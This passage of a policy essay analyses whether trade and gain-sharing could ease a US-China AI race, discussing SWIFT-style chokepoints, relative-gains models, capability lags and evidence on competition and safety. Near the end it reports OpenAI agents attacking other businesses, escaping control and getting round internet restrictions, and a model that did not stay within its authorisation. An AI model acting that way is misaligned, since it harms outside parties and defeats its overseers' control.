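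Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the bank now called Citibank. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. In 1992, SWIFT refused to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. But after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT found it hard to refuse because it kept a copy in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly searched them for terrorists' payments.

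SWIFT became a chokepoint in 2012, when the European Union, under American pressure, banned it from serving certain Iranian banks. Iran's major banks, including its central bank, lost access to the international payment system. Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's priorities in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. After President Trump left the deal in 2018, the threat of American sanctions was enough to make SWIFT drop important Iranian banks again, over the EU's objections. Germany's foreign minister then began discussing a European payment channel that would be less exposed to American pressure.

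A widely used AI service could become a similar hub. Its owner could see what foreign companies and ministries asked it, and could cut them off. To use this power, a government would need legal authority over the owner, not just to have the service located in its territory. Farrell and Newman found that the United States had the legal means to get data from American internet companies but not to make them exclude other countries. Export-control law already lets Washington cut other countries off from chips.

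Supporters of trade can reply with Xu's argument about mutual economic pain. Iran had no comparable hold over the payment system, but China can answer a chip ban by withholding rare earths. Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, adds that fear of interdependence can be self-fulfilling, because governments that treat trade as a threat adopt policies that make great-power conflict more likely.

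Mutual chokepoints probably make both sides more careful, but only while neither can replace what the other supplies. Each has a strong reason to look for a substitute, and whichever finds one first can threaten the other without fearing retaliation. So the restraint may last only a few years, while both governments spend heavily to end their dependence.

### Gains that pay for a rival's weapons

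A government may also refuse a profitable deal because its rival would profit more, which scholars call the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that believers in international institutions had misunderstood why states find it hard to cooperate without a common authority. In a later passage quoted by The Open University, he wrote that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", because their survival depends on those capabilities.

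Governments' concern with relative gains is a serious problem for gain-sharing. In the RAND model, with a first prize of 100 and a shared cost of 25, a second-mover payoff of 60 produced a trust game, assuming each government cared only about its own payoff. If each also subtracts a fraction *r* of its rival's payoff, holding back together is worth 80 − 80*r* to each. A country that races alone gets 75 while its rival gets 35, so racing alone is worth 75 − 35*r*. When *r* is above 1/9, racing is the better choice and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

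More generous sharing can compensate, but the amount required rises quickly. A government that ignores its rival's gains needs a second-mover payoff above 50 for a trust game. That threshold rises to 70 if *r* is 0.25 and to 83 if *r* is 0.5. For a government that cares only about the difference between itself and its rival, even an equal split of the prize would barely be enough.

In a 1991 reply to this line of argument, Snidal found that relative gains matter much less if the original game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, for example, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone is worth 2, so *r* would have to exceed 0.8 before racing alone became more attractive. A concern for relative gains therefore undermines restraint most when restraint is only slightly better than racing.

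Snidal also found that the problem fades when there are more than two competitors. But the AI race has two main contenders, and Snidal agreed that relative gains do obstruct cooperation between two. Grieco disputed even the finding about larger groups, objecting that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*).

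Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, argued that trade has a "security externality", a side effect on national security that buyers and sellers have no reason to consider. Trade makes a country more productive, and it can spend some of the extra income on its armed forces, so a rival's prosperity might be dangerous. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected free trade mostly within alliances, where a partner's stronger army is welcome. However, Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, noted that earlier studies disagreed about how alliances affect trade.

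Economic models also differ on whether trade leads rivals to arm. In Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov's *Arming in the global economy* (2020), trade between two adversaries reduces each one's incentive to arm. In the model from *International Trade and Transnational Insecurity*, free trade can increase arming so much that the cost exceeds the ordinary gains from trade. Both models deal with disputes over productive resources, such as land or oil, so we can't infer much from either about a race for a new technology.

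Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, pointed out that a threatened state can arm too. Suppose trade earns China $30 billion and the United States $10 billion. If China spends a tenth of its gain, $3 billion, on weapons, the United States can match that and still be $7 billion better off. China would have to spend a third of its gain before matching it cost the United States everything it had earned. Morrow concluded that relative gains shouldn't block trade, even between rivals.

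This is a good answer for soybeans or clothing. It is weaker for trade that speeds up advanced AI, because Morrow's argument requires the threatened state to have time to respond. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, as Aschenbrenner expects, a state might not have time to use the money it had saved through trade.

### Which goods bring a rival closer

Some goods help a rival catch up much sooner than others. *Trade in War*, a book about why countries often keep trading with their enemies during wars, suggests that a government can safely sell a product if the enemy couldn't turn it into military strength before the war ended. Crude oil is therefore safer to sell than diesel, which an army can use at once. A government may also keep selling a dangerous product if losing the revenue would damage its long-term security.

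Which exports a government should worry about most depends on how long it expects the AI race to last. A buyer can use chips soon after delivery, but a chipmaking machine is useful only in a factory that may take years to build. A government that expects superintelligence within two years should therefore worry most about selling chips. If it expects the race to last 20 years, it should worry more about selling the machines, because they would let a rival make its own chips indefinitely.

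Revenue is a weak reason to sell chips to a rival. *Trade in War* notes that a country loses little when it stops selling oil to an enemy, since other customers will buy it. The same is true of AI chips as long as demand exceeds supply.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader becomes less careful when chips and know-how help the laggard catch up. The same help would make a pause harder to maintain in Gan's model, where most of the follower's early progress already comes from diffusion. *Safety Not Guaranteed* allows for exceptions.

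One reply is that refusing to sell to a rival only pushes it to make its own technology. American Affairs' *The Economics of Geopolitics* describes China investing heavily in its chip industry after American restrictions, and cites RAND experts who think limited sales could keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. This argument should worry Beijing, whatever its merits for Washington, because it treats the dependence that trade creates as a source of American leverage.

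### A bigger market and a bigger prize

Integration can also make winning more valuable. Farrell and Newman observe that many networked businesses become more efficient or more useful as they grow, which pushes their markets towards one or a few dominant companies. If AI works the same way, opening every country to foreign AI could give the winner customers worldwide. The winner's government would also be able to monitor those customers and cut off their access, a power that is hard to share with other countries.

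Suppose an open market creates extra gains for the two rivals, and the winner of the race takes a share *s*. The gap between winner and loser then changes by 2*s* − 1 times those gains, so it shrinks only if the loser gets more than half of them. A deal that gave the loser 40% would make it richer, but it would also widen the gap and strengthen both countries' motive to race.

Supporters of trade can reply that the loser of the race may well get more than half of the benefit. If several companies sell similar models, competition lowers prices and customers keep most of the gains. Späth describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open-source models match the leading ones within months, which should make it hard for any company to keep prices high for long. But he warns that this may not last, because the leading companies are trying harder to stop others from copying their models.

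The sceptics' last two objections partly conflict. Copying reduces what the winner can earn but also helps the laggard catch up, while protecting the leading models preserves the lead and makes it more profitable. Supporters of integration therefore need a way other than copying to reduce the winner's gains, such as the windfall clause or shared ownership.

### Countries that build their own

A state that fears being cut off has a reason to build its own chips, data centres and models, a policy often called "sovereign AI". Germany had a similar fear before the First World War, when Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables. Farrell and Newman cite research showing that Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

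The British research institute Chatham House argued in a 2026 paper that fear of relying on others was leading more countries to support domestic AI industries, even if the results cost more or were less mature. It named the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine as having growing industries in AI for both civilian and military use.

These efforts vary widely. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", its term for very large AI data centres. In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to compete to build home-grown models. Ukraine's motive is more urgent. Späth reports that more than 200 companies there help to produce AI-powered drones, which can follow a target after Russian jamming cuts their link to the pilot.

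Sceptics conclude that trade can draw more countries into the race by making them afraid of dependence. In models of AI races, more racers usually mean more danger. An agreement between Washington and Beijing also wouldn't bind a third country with its own chips and capable AI systems.

So far, though, few of the new entrants are racing for superintelligence. Chatham House distinguishes the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. It thinks smaller countries are better placed in the last two. A Ukrainian drone that recognises tanks, for example, puts little pressure on American laboratories to skip safety tests. Chatham House also calls its forecast of a more fragmented AI industry speculative.

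Many middle powers may prefer reliable access to full independence. Späth thinks independence at every stage, from chips to models, is implausible for nearly every state. He recommends "managed dependency", in which a country chooses its suppliers carefully, uses several where it can, and negotiates the terms. Europe's gigafactories will need chips designed abroad. The United Arab Emirates went further in May 2025, when it agreed with the United States to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi using American chips. A supplier that wanted fewer countries in the AI race could offer such customers long contracts and a credible promise not to cut them off, though every use of a chokepoint makes that promise harder to believe.

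### Can rivals share the gains without sharing the inputs?

The same chips and models often serve both commerce and war. This weakens the best general reply to the sceptics, which is that rivals could share the gains from AI while restricting trade in what it is made from. According to Späth, for example, the Maven system that helped American planners choose targets in Iran ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, which is also a commercial product. On its busiest days, Maven processed about 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text), roughly as many as 80,000 heavy civilian users would use.

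That is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use AI every week. An army could get that much computing from a small part of a commercial data centre, so a seller that supplied chips to a rival's hospitals and banks could not be sure of keeping them from its army. Limits on the number of chips could do more to slow a race to superintelligence, because training the most advanced models takes far more compute.

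Instead of exporting chips, the United States could keep them in its own data centres and sell China access to finished AI, which would let Washington watch for misuse and stop it. But Washington could also cut off that access, as Iran's banks were cut off from SWIFT, so Beijing might prefer to keep building its own AI. Exporting the chips would give China more security but leave the United States with less control over how they are used.

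The United States could share AI profits with China without also supplying advanced chips. A Chinese fund that received dividends from American AI companies couldn't spend them on the best American chips while export controls remained in force, so supporters of gain-sharing have a reason to keep some controls. The fund could still invest the money in China's own chip industry, but that would take longer to affect the race. Washington could also freeze future payments, which makes dividends safer for the United States to offer than for China to rely on.

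The winner cannot take back some of the gains it shares. If an American AI designed a vaccine or a hardier crop and its owner published the details, China could use them forever.

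## Is there a decisive prize for being first?

Trade can do more to make the race less dangerous if coming second is nearly as good as coming first. A country that can get almost the same AI a few months later has little to fear from losing, and even less if it can buy the winner's products. But if a lead of a few months grows into lasting dominance, hardly any offer of profits or services would make up for losing.

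### How months could become a lasting lead

The argument for a decisive prize is that AI can speed up its own improvement. If a model does much of the work of building its successor, the successor arrives sooner and is better at building the next one. Rendall and colleagues add that better AI could help design and mass-produce chips, and that it attracts investment, which pays for more chips. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance of technology advancing over ten times faster within five years.

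Rendall and his co-authors think the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, have become crucial to AI engineering. In September 2026, Amodei cited the same development as a reason to slow down.

Help with coding doesn't produce runaway progress by itself. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project still takes 55% as long as before, so research goes less than twice as fast. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to speed up nearly everything else too, including experiments that wait for scarce chips.

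Test scores up to April 2026 show fast progress but no clear change in its pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, its o3 model scored 147 in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. OpenAI's best models therefore gained about 10 points a year between the first two dates and 12 points in the year after. That difference is too small to mean much, since Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro is 156 to 167. Companies have released stronger models since then, but even if their scores showed a clear acceleration, higher spending could be the cause.

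Public scores also reveal little about laboratories' unreleased models, where self-improvement would probably appear first. The best evidence would be how much each new model improves on the last for a given amount of compute and human work. If that improvement grew steeply from one model to the next, AI would be speeding up its own development. Outside evaluators could check this if they had the same access as employees, which Anthropic has agreed to give.

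### How far behind the follower is

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. This comparison roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, because the leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026), the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months and seven points. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6, in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4. Including China's closed models would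 make little difference, since Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored only 149.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar lag in cyber capabilities in July 2026. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

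The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the four-month lag nearly eight months. But the people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and if those companies run them badly, the gap looks larger than it is.

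Results also depend on how hard the test is. AISI and its American counterpart tested a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 41 security holes in the Chrome browser and recorded how far it got towards exploiting each one. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. A distilled model may learn common skills more easily than rare ones, and the rare ones could matter most in a conflict.

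### Why the same lag supports both sides

Supporters of trade can argue that a lag of four to seven months makes coming second only a small disadvantage. People who want to win can reply that a month's lead matters more when AI is advancing faster. The next table assumes that the follower reaches every level of capability a fixed time after the leader. As a simplification, it also treats capability as a quantity that can double.

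| Time AI takes to double in capability | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead | Leader's advantage with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The same lag in months leaves the follower only a little worse off than the leader at the slowest pace of progress, but hopelessly behind at the fastest. Sacks's remark that "every month counts" makes most sense to someone who expects progress to become very fast.

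In Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example, one side's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. For a four-month lead to be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, AI would have to make military technology advance 60 times faster. If it advanced ten times faster, a four-month lead would be worth about three years, and a seven-month lead about six. Aschenbrenner was writing about leads of one to three years, which are longer than most estimates of the present lead. Rendall and colleagues also mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant designs have to go through procurement and production before they make a difference.

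The follower eventually reaches the leader's old position, so the lead lasts only if the leader stops its rival in the meantime or keeps pulling ahead. The United States might pull ahead, because it would have better AI to do its research and has about five times as much computing capacity as China. Distillation and spying would help China keep up. Tracking the lag in both months and capability would show whether the United States is pulling ahead, since a constant lag in months would mean a growing gap in capability if progress sped up. The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI's second estimate of the average gap was slightly larger than its first, while the lag AISI found on cyber tasks shrank.

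A short lag isn't always reassuring, even to someone who doubts the prize is decisive. In Roussel and colleagues' model, rivals that are almost level are the most tempted to cut corners.

### Inventing a technology or putting it to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading general-purpose technologies through its whole economy, and he doubts that inventing a technology first is what makes a country powerful. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, keep improving, spread to many industries and make other inventions more useful. The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. Spreading a general-purpose technology is slow and depends on education systems and technical associations that give many people the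 necessary engineering skills.

He compares the two theories in three cases: Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. Japan is perhaps the clearest example. Its companies came to lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that past technological leaders weren't necessarily the countries that monopolised the most advanced inventions.

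Ding and Allan Dafoe make a similar argument about armies in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their main example. They argue that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but after a delay, and give an advantage to armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. If AI follows this pattern, a laboratory's breakthrough won't give its country a better army within months.

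Early evidence on AI use fits Ding's theory fairly well. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), how widely a country uses AI is "fairly independent" of whether it develops AI. The article cites a Microsoft report that ranked the United States only 24th in the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were near the top. It also cites a late-2025 European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, in which only 7% reported significant use of AI. The firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier, as Ding's theory would predict.

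If Ding is right, a country that comes second can still become rich and powerful by adopting the winner's AI, so the second-mover payoff is high. Trade in AI services would make it higher. But a government that worries about relative gains would then have a reason to keep AI services, as well as chips, from a rival that was good at using them. In 2023 Ding thought China was not especially good at this, and concluded that it was far from a science and technology superpower because it was weaker at spreading innovations than at producing them.

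The main weakness in applying Ding's theory to AI is that earlier technologies, such as electricity, needed skilled people to put them to use and couldn't train those people themselves. AI that could do an engineer's job might supply the missing skills itself and spread much faster. Ding's cases are therefore a better guide to AI that helps workers than to AI that replaces them.

Comparing countries could help settle this. If Singapore, which has many AI users but no leading model, gained as much productivity from AI as the United States, that would support Ding. If the countries with the best models pulled ahead in productivity or weapons before others could adapt, a decisive prize would look more likely. It is too early to tell, at least from productivity. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI hadn't really begun to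 show.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Governments won't race for a decisive prize unless they believe in it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, doubts that China is racing for one. In *The most dangerous fiction*, a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

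Rendall and his co-authors largely agree. They don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which would be odd in a race for a decisive weapon. But a country that is behind has less to lose by sharing its models, and could stop once it caught up.

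Others point to the goals and spending of Chinese companies. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a moratorium on superintelligence partly because Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Späth, who believes the United States and China are in a winner-takes-all race, reports that China's four largest internet companies have committed $84 billion to AI infrastructure by 2027.

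Spending is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because the same data centres also serve ordinary customers. The American-led Stargate project alone is supposed to cost $500 billion, about six times what the four Chinese companies have committed. A company's roadmap shows what the company wants, or what it wants investors to believe, and its government may want something else. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China's latest five-year plan also calls for more investment in AI, but to make the country self-reliant and raise productivity while the workforce shrinks. A government could pursue both goals without believing in a decisive prize for being first.

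Späth's view is also hard to reconcile with his finding that open models now catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months. If a lead lasts six months at most, it isn't clear what the winner gains. He could answer that it gains computing power and talent, which are harder to copy than models, but those advantages build up over years and don't depend on reaching a particular milestone first.

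Clearer signs that China is racing would be a state project that pooled its companies' chips and researchers, or an order to stop publishing advanced models. A leaked plan to reach superintelligence before the United States would be even stronger evidence. Not seeing these signs doesn't prove much yet, because China may lack the chips for such a project. If it got the chips and still didn't start one, Ó hÉigeartaigh's case would be much stronger.

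### How a false belief can start a race

Rendall and colleagues warn that if people come to believe China is already racing, China may feel compelled to race. Suppose the United States and China are in a trust game, and each will hold back if it is at least 80% sure that the other will too. Washington is 90% sure at first. Then false reports of a secret Chinese project lower its confidence to 70%, so it relaxes its safety rules and speeds up. Beijing had no plan to race, but now that its rival is racing, it does better to race as well. American officials see the new Chinese project and conclude that the reports were right.

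A false belief has this effect only because both countries would have held back if they had trusted each other. In a prisoner's dilemma they would race even if they knew the truth, so correcting the false reports wouldn't stop them. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore matters most to people who, like Katzke and Futerman, think the AI race is a trust game.

False reports can also benefit the people who spread them. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases when groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. A famous exaggerated threat was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Rendall and colleagues think that some of today's lobbyists probably believe what they say, which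 would make the error harder to correct.

Washington could also make the opposite mistake, dismissing real evidence of a Chinese project and holding back alone. It could recover if American companies could match China's AI within months and that AI took years to change China's economy and army. But if a lead of a few months were decisive, Washington couldn't catch up in time. People who believe in a decisive prize therefore have some reason to act on weaker evidence that China is racing, though doing so also raises the risk that they start the race they fear.

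## Does competitive pressure lower safety in practice?

The race models assume that a developer with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. If that is wrong, sharing the gains from AI could still make a race less hostile, but it would do little for safety. The little direct evidence comes from one experiment, some simulation games, and the recent conduct of governments and companies. Their conduct is the most important evidence but also the hardest to interpret.

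### An AI race in miniature

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

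Only a winner could have an accident, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, the probability of an accident was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. The next table uses these rules to calculate average earnings in a nine-round race.

| What the player and the rival do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
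|---|---|---|---|
| Both are always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both are always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player is Unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The player is always Safe, the rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the two riskier groups, two reckless players do far worse than two careful ones. But in every group, a player who makes one Unsafe move against a careful rival does very well, because that move wins the race at a ninth of the maximum risk.

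After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a taste for gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. The rules may partly explain why people weren't more careful at 90%, since a single Unsafe move is almost as profitable at 90% as at 60%.

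They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. In their most detailed models, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds that a player who had just been Safe would switch to Unsafe by 80–90%. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe would then have about a 65% chance. When they accounted for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, the odds rose by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

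The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, has weaker support. When both players had just been Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 34% in one model and 27% in another, but only the first result was statistically significant. When both had just been Unsafe, the estimates lean slightly the other way, with the leader more likely to be Unsafe again. In simpler models that don't separate these cases, falling behind had no clear effect.

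A more basic problem is that the experiment had no comparison group of people developing their technology alone, so it can't show that competition made anyone less careful. The experiment also leaves out the shared danger, since one player's recklessness could never cause an accident for the other. And the participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, without the advisers, voters and months to decide that a government has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) cites the experiment but cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety.

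Imitation is still the result most worth testing on governments, because each side's choice in a trust game depends on what it expects the other to do. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 60%, the most successful strategy was to play Unsafe first and then copy the rival. At 90%, it was to play Safe first and then copy. If states behaved this way, a high enough risk would make it worthwhile to start with a Safe move, and the other side might follow.

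### What players do in simulation games

Simulation games give people roles closer to those of real decision-makers. In one such game, Intelligence Rising, four teams typically play technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the teams playing companies generally end up racing, and often emphasise safety to governments while neglecting it internally.

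The companies' double-dealing in the game is a reason to want outside evaluators inside real laboratories. But the game is limited evidence that competition causes recklessness. Its players know it is about an AI race, and some may race because they think they are supposed to.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which players advise the US president. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a real advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Some players worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity and wanted to speed up American AI or hold China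 back. Others worried more about safety and would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

The players all faced the same Chinese programme, so competition alone didn't determine their advice, and their beliefs about the prize and the danger also mattered. The rules they often recommended relaxing were on energy supply, and a government can build power stations faster without skipping safety tests. RAND has run 52 exercises across nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of its team. But the Chinese programme was part of every run of this scenario, so we can't tell what the same players would have advised without it.

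### Governments that cite their rivals

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives an American example of politicians using the race to argue against regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the race to China. Two months earlier, OpenAI had warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

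This shows that politicians and companies use the race as an argument, but not that the argument changed anyone's mind. A company that dislikes regulation has reason to mention China even if it isn't worried about China. The moratorium would also have covered far more than the most advanced AI. For example, it would have stopped states from regulating how landlords use AI to choose tenants, which would do nothing to prevent a Chinese superintelligence. Congress never enacted the moratorium, so the argument doesn't always succeed.

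In September 2026 the Trump administration again declined to set binding limits and instead signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. Foreign competition was at least part of the reason, since Trump had answered Amodei's call for a slower pace by saying he wanted to stay ahead of China. Its influence is hard to measure, because the administration favours light regulation in other industries and might have refused binding limits anyway.

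The European Union's delay of parts of its AI Act is weaker evidence that competition lowers safety. In July 2026 a new law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Foreign competition probably contributed, since the European Commission had been stressing competitiveness since at least April 2025, when it said it wanted Europe to lead the world in AI. But the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The postponed duties also mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, which have little to do with the race to build the most powerful models. The same law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

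China has tightened some rules on its own companies despite its rivalry with the United States. In July 2026 it began regulating AI services that imitate human interaction. The South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents. However, rules for humanlike chatbots barely slow the training of more powerful models, so they don't show what China would do if safety and speed seriously conflicted. Regulation can even help a country compete. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push big technology companies towards fields such as AI.

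Abiri also doubts that rules slow developers down much. He cites a review of research which found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. If AI is similar, a government that drops its safety rules accepts more danger and gets little speed in return. But AI may differ, because a factory can keep running after it fits a filter, while a laboratory that must finish its safety tests before training the next model may have to wait.

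### Laboratories that slowed down

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits the race models better than anything these governments did. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows.

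Competitive pressure can also come from domestic rivals. OpenAI threatens Anthropic's lead more directly than any company in China does, and Congress could relieve that pressure with a law that slowed both. Fear of China is one reason Congress might not pass such a law, so the race between nations could still matter indirectly.

Six months later, both companies paused some of their work. After its agents' attack in July, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had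 not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

Competitors do sometimes slow down for safety, even during an international race. But this contradicts only the simplest version of the prediction, that competition prevents any such slowdown. In the race models, a leader has room for some caution, and a delay of a few weeks uses up little of a lead of about seven months over Chinese companies. OpenAI's training pauses also came after its agents had escaped its control. A laboratory might take too many risks beforehand and still stop once its agents have attacked somebody, so we can't infer from the pauses whether competition made the attack more likely.

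OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results is better evidence against the prediction. But holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow a company's internal progress. Stronger evidence would be a pause long enough for a company to lose its lead, without a recent accident to prompt it.

Competition could also lower safety without making anyone less careful. If a cautious developer slows down and reckless ones don't, a reckless one becomes slightly more likely to finish first. Rendall and colleagues raise this possibility and cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

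### Why drug companies don't skip their trials

A drug company gains a lot by reaching the market first, yet drug companies don't generally compete by abandoning safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) think the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Regulators can punish them, injured people can sue, and customers can go elsewhere. Many industries also set their own standards. Companies still race, but these pressures set a minimum level of safety.

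Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought the same pressures were weaker for AI companies. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, so a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Companies can also move abroad, and countries may compete to attract them with looser rules.

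*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes comments on both sides. In one, an expert predicts that firms will release models even when they know serious harm is likely. In another, an expert suggests that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the public backlash, and proposes that they set up a shared insurance company and police each other through it. Similar worries may help explain the 2026 pauses, since an American company whose agents attack other businesses risks lawsuits, new laws and lost customers.

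Most of these pressures are weak or missing between states. No regulator can order the United States or China to stop. States can in principle be liable for harm abroad, but they seldom pay. The Soviet Union gave Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory in 1978, but it paid its neighbours nothing for the fallout from Chernobyl. The closest equivalent to industry self-regulation is a voluntary declaration. Even for companies, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

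Voters may partly offset competitive pressure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged different approaches to regulating AI. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Elected governments therefore have some reason to be careful. But voters can punish only their own government, and they might stop preferring safety if they were warned that China was about to win.

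Trade can create pressure for safety, because a country that sells AI services worldwide may lose foreign customers, such as hospitals and banks, if its models turn out to be unsafe. This works only if buyers can recognise an unsafe model and have another supplier to switch to. Like rules on market access, this pressure doesn't affect military systems or models that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

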